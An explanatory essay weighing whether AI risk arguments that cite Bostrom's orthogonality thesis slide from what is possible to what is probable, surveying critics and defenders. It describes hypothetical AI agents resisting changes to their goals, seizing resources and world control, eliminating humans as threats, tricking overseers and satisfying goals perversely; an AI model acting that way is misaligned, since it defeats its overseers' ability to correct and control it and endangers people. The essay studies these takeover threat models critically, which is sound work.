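# The motte-and-bailey charge against AI risk arguments that use the orthogonality thesis

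## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what is a motte-and-bailey?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the thesis under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could endanger people. Some critics don't dispute the thesis itself but object that its proponents defend a modest claim about what is possible when challenged, and otherwise rely on a much bolder claim about what will probably happen. This manoeuvre is called a motte-and-bailey, after a kind of medieval castle.

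The motte-and-bailey charge is a criticism of one way of arguing for AI risk. Someone could fully accept it and still fear AI for other reasons, so whether the charge is right doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom states the thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He asks the reader to picture a graph of logically possible artificial agents, with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other. According to the thesis, nearly every point on the graph corresponds to such an agent.

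Bostrom says "more or less" any goal because he allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of goals. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers further counterexamples, which depend on the agent's environment. It interprets Bostrom's hedges to mean that he was describing what we should typically expect to be possible, rather than stating an infallible principle. Even on that looser reading, the thesis is still about what is possible.

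Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or decency. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony on a future Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be superb at working out how to get what he wants, which is all that intelligence in this sense requires. He treats moral truth the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a system might plan brilliantly without the faculty needed to grasp them. A reader who believes that no truly wise being could be cruel therefore need not disagree with Bostrom,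 because "wise" means more than his "intelligent".

The words "could in principle" matter most for the dispute. In a footnote Bostrom explains that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and that it does not follow that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects human beings. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk, has a version that does concern difficulty, on which an agent with a given goal need be no harder to build or run than the goal is to pursue.)

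The paperclip maximizer, the stock illustration of the orthogonality thesis, is older than the thesis itself. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that it is "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist every attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he described how well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, leading the machine to turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The 2012 paper gives similar examples, including a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. These examples need only be coherent to illustrate the thesis, so someone can agree that a paperclip maximizer could exist without expecting one.

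The argument that an odd goal would be dangerous relies on Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, which says that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. Survival, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal, and an agent that lets others change its goals will probably not achieve its current ones. The paperclip maximizer could therefore harm people without malice, because they are made of matter it can use and might try to switch it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that the idea is appealing because someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict some of its behaviour. How much they could predict is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that certain means would be useful for many goals,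 that many intelligent agents would pursue those means, and that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

### From possible to probable

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. This is a reply to people who believe that intelligent systems have good goals by nature, but it doesn't show which goals such systems usually have. Finding that out would require studying how they are built and trained.

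Statements about the goals of AI divide in the same way:

- There exists a possible agent that is highly intelligent and has goal G.
- The probability that the AI we build has goal G is high.

A single coherent example is enough to make the first statement true. The second depends on how an AI is actually built and trained, and its probability could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly one even if the first is true. If Bostrom is right, the first statement holds for almost every goal G. The second cannot hold so widely. If G stands for an agent's complete set of final goals, an agent can have only one G at a time, so at most one G can have a probability above one half. Arguments about risk therefore concern the probability that an AI will have any of the whole class of goals that are harmful to people.

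Writers who worry about AI have noted the gap themselves. An introductory article, *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, says that on its own the thesis makes unaligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that lacks the goals people want it to have, possible but not likely. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) compares this to a species that strives for its own extinction, which is possible but which nobody should expect natural selection to produce. The paper then gives separate reasons for thinking that current training methods could lead to dangerous goals. In Tarsney's reconstruction of the case for catastrophic risk, the thesis establishes only that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. The argument also needs the premises that giving an AI the right values is hard,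 or at least hard to be sure of before release, and that a superhuman agent pursuing power would be a catastrophe. Tarsney himself is unsure how hard it is to get the values right.

This section distinguishes three claims, following *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that accuses AI safety advocates of switching between them.

| Name | Claim | What it would take to support it |
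|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist, so nothing guarantees benevolence | An argument that such agents are coherent |
| Likelihood claim | There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have goals harmful to people | Evidence about how developers build AI and what goals result |
| Independence claim | Intelligence tells us almost nothing about goals, so harmful goals are almost certain | Evidence that goals do not vary with intelligence, and a reason to think that nearly all the goals an AI might end up with are harmful |

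Getting from the independence of intelligence and goals to near-certain harm takes an unstated step, which is that most possible goals are bad for us and so an AI's goals will probably be bad. This counting argument treats an AI's goal as something like a random draw from all possible goals. Independence alone is not enough, because if every machine ever built wanted only to help people, however intelligent it was, intelligence and goals would still be independent but no machine would have harmful goals.

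The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to read the independence claim into Bostrom's definition. But perpendicular axes only determine which combinations a graph can show. A chart of people's height against their weight has perpendicular axes, and the people on it still cluster along a diagonal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) merges the independence and possibility claims. It argues against "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which it equates with the view that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal. It objects that evolved intelligence is bound up with what an organism needs to survive and flourish. This objection has some force against the independence claim but does little to weaken the possibility claim, which also covers agents that never evolved.

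### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term motte-and-bailey in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), a polemic against postmodernist writing about truth and reason. The term refers to a castle with a stone tower on a mound, the motte, and surrounding land, the bailey, enclosed by a ditch or similar barrier. People wanted to be in the bailey, but under heavy attack they withdrew to the motte, which was dark and dank but very hard to capture, and came out again once the attackers gave up. Shackel uses "bailey" for a position that its proponents want but can only lightly defend, and "motte" for the safe, dull position to which they retreat.

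Shackel's simplest case is the Troll's Truism, an ambiguous statement with one reading that is exciting but false and another that is true but trivial. For example, Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called a book *The Social Construction of Reality*, but explained early in it that they meant the social construction of belief. Few people would dispute that beliefs have social origins. The title is exciting because it can also be read as saying that reality itself is socially constructed. Shackel holds that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is always fatal to it, because the diagnosis reveals that the doctrine survived only through "systematic vacillation" between the two positions.

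Many people now speak of the motte-and-bailey fallacy, but Shackel's own term was "Motte and Bailey Doctrine". He later explained that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions, which can have a motte and a bailey before anyone has argued badly from it. The retreat to the motte doesn't always involve equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. Such a doctrine does create openings for fallacies, and the basic one is to present the arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey. A crude example would be "A paperclip maximizer could exist, so advanced AI will probably be hostile". Since the fault can lie in a doctrine, Shackel thought it fair to criticise its adherents even when some of them advance the bailey and others hold the motte.

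The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much larger audience, most fully in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). He classes it as a fallacy and describes it as something a person does in an argument. The person makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, claims to have meant that all along, and returns to the bold statement when the argument is over. One of his examples, about believers in a technological "singularity", is closely related to AI risk. Some of them say it is certain to come because the word only means a time when technology has become too different to imagine. The rest of the time they use the word for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence, which needs much more evidence.

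Alexander also described the reverse of a motte-and-bailey, weak-manning, in which a critic attacks a real but unusually poor version of a view as if it were the whole view. Basing a motte-and-bailey charge on the most careless sentence by any AI safety advocate would be weak-manning. For both problems, Alexander recommends dropping the contested label and arguing about specific propositions.

### What the charge has to show

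Plenty of honest argument looks like this from a distance. As *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, points out, it is normal for a philosophical position to have a well-defended core with a region of suggestion and guesswork around it. Someone who abandons the bold claim under attack and stays with the modest one has made a concession. Someone who returns to the bold claim with a defence built for it has made a reply. The fault lies in going back and forth without ever defending the outer ground. A charge of motte-and-bailey against a writer on AI therefore has to pass four tests:

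1. The modest claim is what the writer defends. Faced with an objection, he or she argues for the possibility claim.
2. The bold claim is what the writer relies on. Some forecast or recommendation in the work needs the likelihood claim or the independence claim, and would not follow from the possibility claim.
3. The same person, or the same text, does both.
4. No separate argument connects the two. If the writer gives independent reasons for thinking harmful goals likely, the bold claim rests on those reasons. They may be bad reasons, but then the complaint is about a bad argument.

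The third test is stricter than Shackel's standard because people who level the charge at a group can wrongly accuse some of its members. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines three groups. One always makes a sensible claim, another always makes a crazy one, and only the third is guilty, because it asserts the crazy claim and retreats to the sensible one. An outsider who mistakes them for a single group will blame them all, and members of the first group can't clear themselves, because every quotation they produce looks like more of the motte. *mob and bailey* illustrates the same mistake with a dialogue in which a woman named Amy appears to be talking to one man, Bob, who is courteous in one line and insulting in the next. When the dialogue is repeated with the correct names, the insults turn out to come from someone called Bella. *Motte/bailey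 doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* says the pattern can arise without planning, when many people form their opinions more or less independently and argue in the same place.

Shackel's looser standard suits a movement whose members profess the same beliefs. The people who invoke the orthogonality thesis range from academic philosophers to anonymous forum users, and they disagree about how likely disaster is, so it would be unfair to hold one responsible for another's claims. Still, when some people make the cautious claim and others make the bold one, they can mislead an audience even if each speaker is consistent. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post, quotes an account of "hedge drift", in which an author states a claim with caveats and other people drop the caveats as they repeat it. The author then benefits from the spread of the bold claim while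 having to defend only the cautious one. To tell who is complicit, one reply to *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposes asking whether the careful speaker would publicly tell his or her own side that the bold claim is false. An author who corrects allies in this way has a good answer to the charge. Silence is more suspicious, but it isn't enough to meet the third test.

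## What exactly do the critics allege?

The fullest version of the charge is *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which Sasha Cooper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 May 2022. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many regard AI as a top priority. Cooper alleges that AI safety advocates in the movement tend to slide between the possibility claim, the likelihood claim and the independence claim. According to Cooper, this makes hostile AI seem more probable than the evidence warrants, and the movement may be spending too much on preventing it.

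### Cooper's argument

Cooper thinks the possibility claim is a reasonable answer to anyone who finds it obvious that AI will behave morally. Every intelligent creature we know of evolved on Earth, and Bostrom pointed out that an artificial mind need not share the motives of an evolved social species, such as loyalty to a group or resentment of free-riders. But the claim shows only that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is logically and physically possible.

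Cooper adds that even this modest claim could turn out to be false, because an undiscovered law might connect some feature of intelligence to some feature of motivation. Before anyone discovered the law of gravity, Cooper argues, a guess at its exact form would have looked wildly improbable. This is the weakest step in the essay, because it appeals to what is merely conceivable and gives no reason to expect such a law. Cooper objects to this kind of reasoning elsewhere.

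The more important complaint is about the word "orthogonality". Cooper looked at two threads on a statistics question-and-answer site and found that the most popular comments took "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated". Someone familiar with that usage who hears that intelligence and goals are orthogonal will conclude that knowing an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals. This is the independence claim, which, combined with the counting argument, leads to the conclusion that disaster is nearly certain.

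Cooper finds similar ambiguity in *General purpose intelligence*, a paper in which Stuart Armstrong defends a version of Bostrom's thesis. Armstrong sets out to show that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals. He then rephrases this as the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Cooper believes Armstrong meant that few pairings are impossible, but thinks the sentence reads more naturally as saying that all goals are about equally likely. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on Cooper's essay, called this unfair and said that anyone who reads the sentence that way doesn't know what "constraint" means. Armstrong's text supports Byrnes. The phrase "could have" is about what is possible, and so is his warning that the thesis "taken literally, is false" because some motivations are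 mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. Cooper replied that a misreading still matters if people act on it.

A second criticism of Armstrong is harder to answer. He argues against someone who believes that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He lists what such a person would have to accept, including that a superintelligence could always trick its overseers, however careful they were. Cooper points out that every item on the list could be false while superintelligences still tended strongly towards similar goals, as human beings do. Refuting the view that they must converge therefore leaves open whether they will. Armstrong's argument only rules out a guarantee, but he concludes that we "cannot rely on" an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. In ordinary speech, people say they rely on things that are less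 than certain, such as economic patterns, so a reader could easily take this as a warning that the danger is substantial.

Cooper wrote the essay after several conversations with effective altruists, who answered Cooper's doubts about the size of the risk from AI by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about intelligence and motivation as orthogonal axes. The line illustrates a conclusion without arguing for it. It also doesn't address Cooper's doubts, which were about how likely harm is, not whether it is possible. These conversations are the closest thing in the essay to a real motte-and-bailey, but the reader has only Cooper's recollection of them. Cooper also ran two small polls and quoted a few popular works to show how widespread the bolder reading is.

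Byrnes and Cooper disagreed about what a statistical relationship between intelligence and goals would be. Byrnes was willing to say that there is roughly no such relationship across all possible intelligent algorithms. But he thought an AI built by human programmers was much less likely to have a randomly selected goal, because programmers don't choose algorithms blindly. Cooper could make no sense of a statistical relationship among merely possible algorithms. Cooper said that age and death are statistically related, and that nobody withdraws that claim because the space of possible old people is huge.

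Cooper calls the likelihood claim plausible and leaves it open, but insists that it needs its own evidence. The shared origin of all known intelligence could be evidence for or against it. Minds with a different origin might have very different motives, or it might be that only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce intelligence. Cooper lists nine ways in which intelligence and benign goals might go together, without assigning a probability to any of them. Some are speculative, for example that no system could model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Cooper considers a mundane one perhaps the most important. If human-friendly goals are not much harder to build in than others, most advanced AIs will have them, because the vast majority of developers want that.

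*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* ends by recommending that people refer to the orthogonality thesis "sparingly if at all", because its name is misleading and it tells us almost nothing about how probable any particular motivation is. Cooper writes that neither Bostrom's paper nor Armstrong's seems intended to mislead. Cooper thinks any uncertainty about whether AI will have good goals is a reason for concern, but that other problems deserve more attention the more confident we are that its goals will be good.

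In the essay, Cooper therefore accuses Bostrom and Armstrong of ambiguous wording. Cooper makes the more serious accusation, switching between claims, mostly against unnamed members of a movement, and rarely shows the same person defending the modest claim and relying on a bold one.

### Earlier versions

Commenters on LessWrong made this complaint before Cooper, in the first years after Bostrom's paper. They objected that a thesis about possibility could not support the conclusions people wanted to draw from it. One asked readers to suppose that the only practical routes to superintelligence severely limit its goals. Developers might have to evolve it, for instance, or upload the smartest humans and let them modify themselves. The thesis would still be true in principle, but it would have no bearing on the machines anyone could make.

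Another commenter pointed out that the argument for danger is a chain of premises that must all hold, and the probability that they all hold can't exceed that of the least likely one. Suppose an argument has four premises, and three of them have a probability of 0.9, each given the ones before it. If the fourth also has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four hold is about 0.66. If all we know about the fourth is that it is possible, its probability could be one in a million, and the probability that all four hold would be even lower. Demanding action anyway because the stakes are so vast would be what philosophers call a Pascal's mugging, an appeal to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The commenter's point applies to any argument of this form, so a defender needs at least a rough estimate of how likely harmful goals are.

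In a related exchange, a critic granted that 99% of possible AIs might care nothing for people but denied that this gives us a 99% chance of building one by accident, because possible minds have to be weighted by what researchers are trying to do and are able to do. The other party replied that human-friendly minds are such a small target that researchers would probably miss even if they aimed. This is a good reply if the target is that small and the aim that poor, but it is an argument about how hard the target is to hit, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't support it. Some participants who were worried about AI also suggested dropping the name "orthogonality", because it sounds like a claim of full independence. Cooper, who is on the other side of the debate, made the same recommendation years later.

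Anton Geraschenko described the switch in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment posted on 15 January 2016 on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published explanations of ideas in AI alignment. Geraschenko (2016) wrote that the thesis can be "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they want to use it. He added that the person using it may not notice the switch.

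Geraschenko tested the thesis on agents with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Proponents he had spoken to said such preferences don't count as goals, so he wanted to know what does. If "any goal" means any goal that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, he thought the thesis was probably false, because a better understanding would rule out more. If it means any goal a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology.

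Yudkowsky answered that nothing important depends on circular preferences. A paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI should both still be possible without them. He also defended the appeal to the number of possible minds, at least as a first step. Each possible mind, he said, is another chance for a claim about all AIs to be wrong and for a claim that at least one AI has some property to be right. Geraschenko compared this to inferring that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. Yudkowsky agreed that the number of possible minds isn't enough on its own and pointed to stronger arguments, including work on whether agents could keep arbitrary goals stable.

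This dispute is mostly about how far the possibility claim extends, whereas Cooper's is about the step from possible to probable. Geraschenko came closer to Cooper's objection at the end, when he said the arguments don't show that the thesis is true "for agents we ought to care about".

### Trivial, false or unintelligible?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose condensed the objection into three readings of the thesis. It is trivial if it means only that an agent with a given intelligence and goal is logically possible, false if it is about the probability that such pairs will occur, and unintelligible if it means anything else. The first two readings resemble Shackel's Troll's Truism. Belrose has also accused Bostrom of inferring probability from possibility in his book *Superintelligence*.

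Belrose's trilemma leaves out some important readings. It is fair to call the independence claim false, since developers plainly influence which goals their systems end up with. The likelihood claim is also about probability, but nothing in the trilemma refutes it. Someone who says there is a one in ten chance that advanced AI will have harmful goals may be wrong, but only evidence about AI could show that.

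Her options also miss Yudkowsky's tractability version, on which, in the words of Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an agent involves "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond that of its goal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor interprets this in terms of the length and intricacy of a program:

complexity of the agent ≈ complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal

This is a stronger claim than logical possibility, which would hold even if such an agent had to be monstrously complicated, but it isn't a forecast of which agents people will build. When a commenter raised this version with Belrose, she called it pretty obviously false. She argued that knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals, and that some goals are harder to instil because the relevant training data is harder to find. This is a reasonable point about training, but Yudkowsky's claim is about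 which designs exist, not how easily today's methods would find them. Belrose also understood the claim well enough to reject it, so it can't be unintelligible.

Taylor also points out that the words "could in principle" in Bostrom's definition are consistent with some combinations of intelligence and goal being far more natural and likely than others.

Belrose has a stronger point when she calls the possibility claim trivial, though whether a claim is trivial depends partly on whether anyone in the audience denies it. One commenter who disagreed with her conceded that the thesis is obvious, adding that it was meant to be, and that people do quote it as if it made harmful AI likely, which creates a motte-and-bailey in practice. But the commenter argued that misuse of the thesis doesn't make it wrong.

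### The paperclip maximizer's "two jobs"

The most recent version of the charge concerns whether an AI would keep a strange goal. It appears in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong on 30 April 2026 by a writer using the name lumpenspace. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible in principle, but objects that the paperclip maximizer "does two jobs" in discussions of AI. It legitimately illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but it also leads people to assume that an AI could improve itself indefinitely, reflect on its origins and still want nothing but paperclips. Lumpenspace regards that second use as a sleight of hand.

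Against this assumption, Lumpenspace argues that if many AIs are improving themselves and competing for resources, the winners should be those that value intelligence and the ability to act for their own sake, an idea that comes from the philosopher Nick Land. An AI that wants paperclips has to preserve the idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes radically. It also has to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly. Each of these puts it at a disadvantage, which could be decisive in a close race. Human history serves as weak evidence, since evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and that urge grew into a desire to map the cosmic microwave background.

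The usual answer is that a paperclip maximizer could do science and gather resources as means to its end, so its goal would put it at no disadvantage to its rivals. Lumpenspace accepts that it could behave this way for a time but doubts that its motives would survive reflection and competition. Lumpenspace considers lock-in the strongest objection, since an AI with a foolish goal needs to win only once, after which it has no competitors. Lumpenspace replies that such a ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't foresee, all of which require more intelligence. This shows that the ruler would need intelligence, but not that it would come to want intelligence for its own sake. Lumpenspace also names findings that would count against this view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes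 in how they understand the world.

Several readers objected that nobody holds the view under attack. One asked who had ever said that we should expect a self-improving AI to keep a crude goal from its training. This reader said the orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and called it trivially false that competition would produce every goal equally often. Another pointed out that AI safety researchers already think keeping goals stable through self-modification takes careful effort, and that this is a large part of why they expect alignment to be hard.

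That defence only partly succeeds. Lumpenspace restated the target as the view that there is a significant risk of an AI reaching superintelligence while still pursuing a valueless goal, and the second of these critics endorsed that view. So someone does hold a view close to the one under attack. But the critic added that the risk of misalignment depends on further arguments, and that selection doesn't always determine an agent's final goals. A different reader noticed that lumpenspace's target kept changing. In the post, lumpenspace opposed the idea that an AI "should be expected" to keep a thin goal, but in a later note opposed the idea that it "can". Those are very different claims, and a critic who complains about slides from possible to probable should distinguish them.

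A reader more sympathetic to the post recalled many discussions in which someone suggested that an AI would adopt a complex, interesting goal, and others simply answered "orthogonality thesis". The reader had no specific example ready when pressed for one. Cooper had reported the same experience four years earlier.

The selection argument is open to doubt. One commenter observed that ants are very successful without being clever, and that small agents that can copy themselves quickly might outcompete very intelligent ones. Another noted that physics students don't usually change their tastes when they learn quantum mechanics, so a new picture of reality need not bring new goals. Someone else answered that losing faith in God often does change what people want. Even if lumpenspace is right that goals aren't independent of intelligence, people would be no safer, because an AI that valued intelligence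 above everything could be completely indifferent to them, as the post acknowledges.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

A different equivocation charge appears in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, and it is easy to confuse with Cooper's. The standard case for AI risk, according to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, has two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
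2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

These premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. It means general intelligence in the first, the whole range of human cognitive abilities extended beyond the human level, and instrumental intelligence in the second, skill at achieving given goals. An argument is invalid if its key term changes meaning between premises.

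The critics then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, so a being that surpasses people at nearly everything could presumably do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board.

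To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about more than the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program that can work this out, and can even conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet the argument assumes that it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. One could defend the argument by assuming that no goal is better than any other, but they say its proponents have neither stated nor justified that assumption. They concede that they could be mistaken and that even a purely instrumental AI could do great damage.

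Cooper grants that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and asks what that implies about probability. Müller and Cannon doubt that a generally intelligent being could have almost any goal. If they are right, even the motte is hard to defend, at least for the kind of AI that people fear most.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that both premises can use "intelligence" in the same instrumental sense, because all reasoning, including reasoning about ethics, can serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it could judge the alternatives only by its current goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to care about ecosystems would judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, and would usually decide to stay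 as it is. It might agree to change its goal, however, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip and offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> of them in return.

Häggström deals with the Go program in the same way. He says it could consider the idea that killing all humans has negative utility, but would reject it, because to an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, he says, and the idea is false by the program's own standard.

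Häggström admits that his reply depends on there being no other standard that the program would have to respect. His reasoning would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. Lumpenspace attacks the same assumption on different grounds. If an AI can have such a goal, Häggström has answered Müller and Cannon, since an agent could then be capable in every domain and still judge everything by how many paperclips result.

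He has not shown that such an agent is likely, so his conclusion is modest. By "risk" he means a probability above zero, and he argues that doubts about objective morality can't reduce it to zero. He doesn't want readers to take "nonzero" to mean "tiny", and says his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10%, for reasons he gives at length in a separate book.

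## Did Bostrom argue from possible to likely?

Belrose's accusation concerns two chapters of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his 2012 paper, Bostrom had defended the possibility claim and said little about what an AI would probably want. In the book, he goes further and concludes that, unless someone makes an effort to prevent it, the first superintelligence may have a goal that is worthless to people. He supports this conclusion with another premise, that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than humane ones. The premise is doubtful, and Bostrom makes it very easy to overlook, but because he uses it, he doesn't infer probability from possibility alone.

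### The 2012 paper

Bostrom opens the paper by asking the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but they are close neighbours in that space because their brains have nearly the same architecture. An intelligent alien would probably have some familiar motives, such as finding food or protecting its offspring, because it too would have evolved, but an AI need not have any of them.

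Bostrom uses this picture to warn against projecting human motives onto machines, and he concludes only that an AI "need not care intrinsically" about the things that evolved creatures care about. He doesn't make the counting argument that someone could build from the picture, which is that human-like minds occupy a tiny region of the space, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly lie outside it.

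He then considers an objection. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent system would come to hold certain beliefs, for instance about right and wrong, and these beliefs would give it certain motives. The philosopher David Hume would have denied this, because he thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but doesn't want to depend on it, so he describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

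- An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motives that its beliefs produce.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- Someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, but still pursues whatever goal its makers chose.

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper objects that each of these arguments depends on an assumption that could easily be false. Cooper treats them as evidence that intelligence and goals are unlikely to be related in practice. They would be weak evidence for that, but Bostrom uses them only to show that refuting Hume would not be enough to refute the orthogonality thesis.

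Bostrom goes beyond the orthogonality thesis in one sentence of the paper. After giving examples of strange goals, such as counting grains of sand, he says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values. He offers no argument for this claim about which goals are easy to install, and he says in his footnote on logical possibility that the thesis is not about ease.

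Cooper read the sentence as asserting a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and motivation, though not a comforting one. That isn't quite right, because simple goals could be easier to install than complex ones at every level of intelligence. In that case, we could infer a good deal about an AI's goals from knowing that its makers were in a hurry, but nothing from knowing how intelligent it was.

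Bostrom also thinks people can predict a superintelligence's motives to some extent. If its designers are skilled enough to give it the goal they want, it will pursue that goal, so it helps to know who they are and what they want. If engineers create it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Bostrom's phrase "the independence of intelligence and final goals" sounds like the independence claim, but he doesn't infer that an AI's goals will almost certainly be harmful, and his methods of prediction would make little sense if he thought so.

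At the end of the paper, Bostrom says that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build than a benevolent one. He draws no conclusion about which people will build.

### The argument in *Superintelligence*

The book repeats much of the paper, often word for word, but adds an explanation of why simple goals would be easier. It isn't hard to write a program that counts how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored, but it is very hard to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. Bostrom says that simple, meaningless goals are easier for people to code and for an AI to learn. A programmer who wanted to get an AI working as quickly as possible, and didn't much care what it did, would therefore choose one. Bostrom gives this explanation in chapter 7, alongside the orthogonality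 thesis, but doesn't derive it from the thesis.

Chapter 8 asks in its title whether the default outcome is doom. Its opening argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. Its goals would then shape the future.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, nobody can assume that it will have benevolent goals just because it is intelligent.
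3. It is technically much easier to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi than one that values human welfare.
4. So, unless someone makes a special effort, the first superintelligence may have some simple or arbitrary goal of this kind.
5. By instrumental convergence, an agent with such a goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats.
6. People consist of useful resources, need many others in order to survive, and might be a threat.
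7. So humanity could easily become extinct, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence.

Bostrom hedges almost every step. He says that he is outlining an argument and that it has loose ends. A forum commenter who defended the book against Belrose on another point still complained that its many "could"s don't necessarily add up to a high probability.

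"Default" also has a special meaning here. In ordinary speech, the default outcome is the one to expect. In step 4, it is what may happen if nobody makes a special effort, and developers might well make one. The overall probability of harmful goals depends on both cases:

P(harmful) = P(no effort) × P(harmful, if no effort) + P(effort) × P(harmful, if effort)

Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 95% chance of trying to prevent harmful goals, and that such goals would be 90% likely if they didn't try. If their efforts fail one time in ten, the overall probability of harmful goals is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. If their efforts fail half the time, it is 0.52. Step 4 is about the 90% figure, which makes little difference in this example. The result depends mostly on how often a serious effort would fail.

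Much of the rest of chapter 8 is about how such efforts could fail. Bostrom admits it might seem incredible that a project would release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it, or that the rest of society would let this happen. One of his answers is that a goal can be met in ways that the people who set it didn't foresee, which he calls perverse instantiation. An AI whose goal is to make us smile could paralyse our facial muscles into permanent smiles, and one whose goal is to make us happy could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

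Bostrom imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligence given the goal of making us happy would surely understand what we meant. He replies that it may understand, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. This is a fair use of the possibility claim, because the reader has assumed that understanding guarantees good behaviour, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute that.

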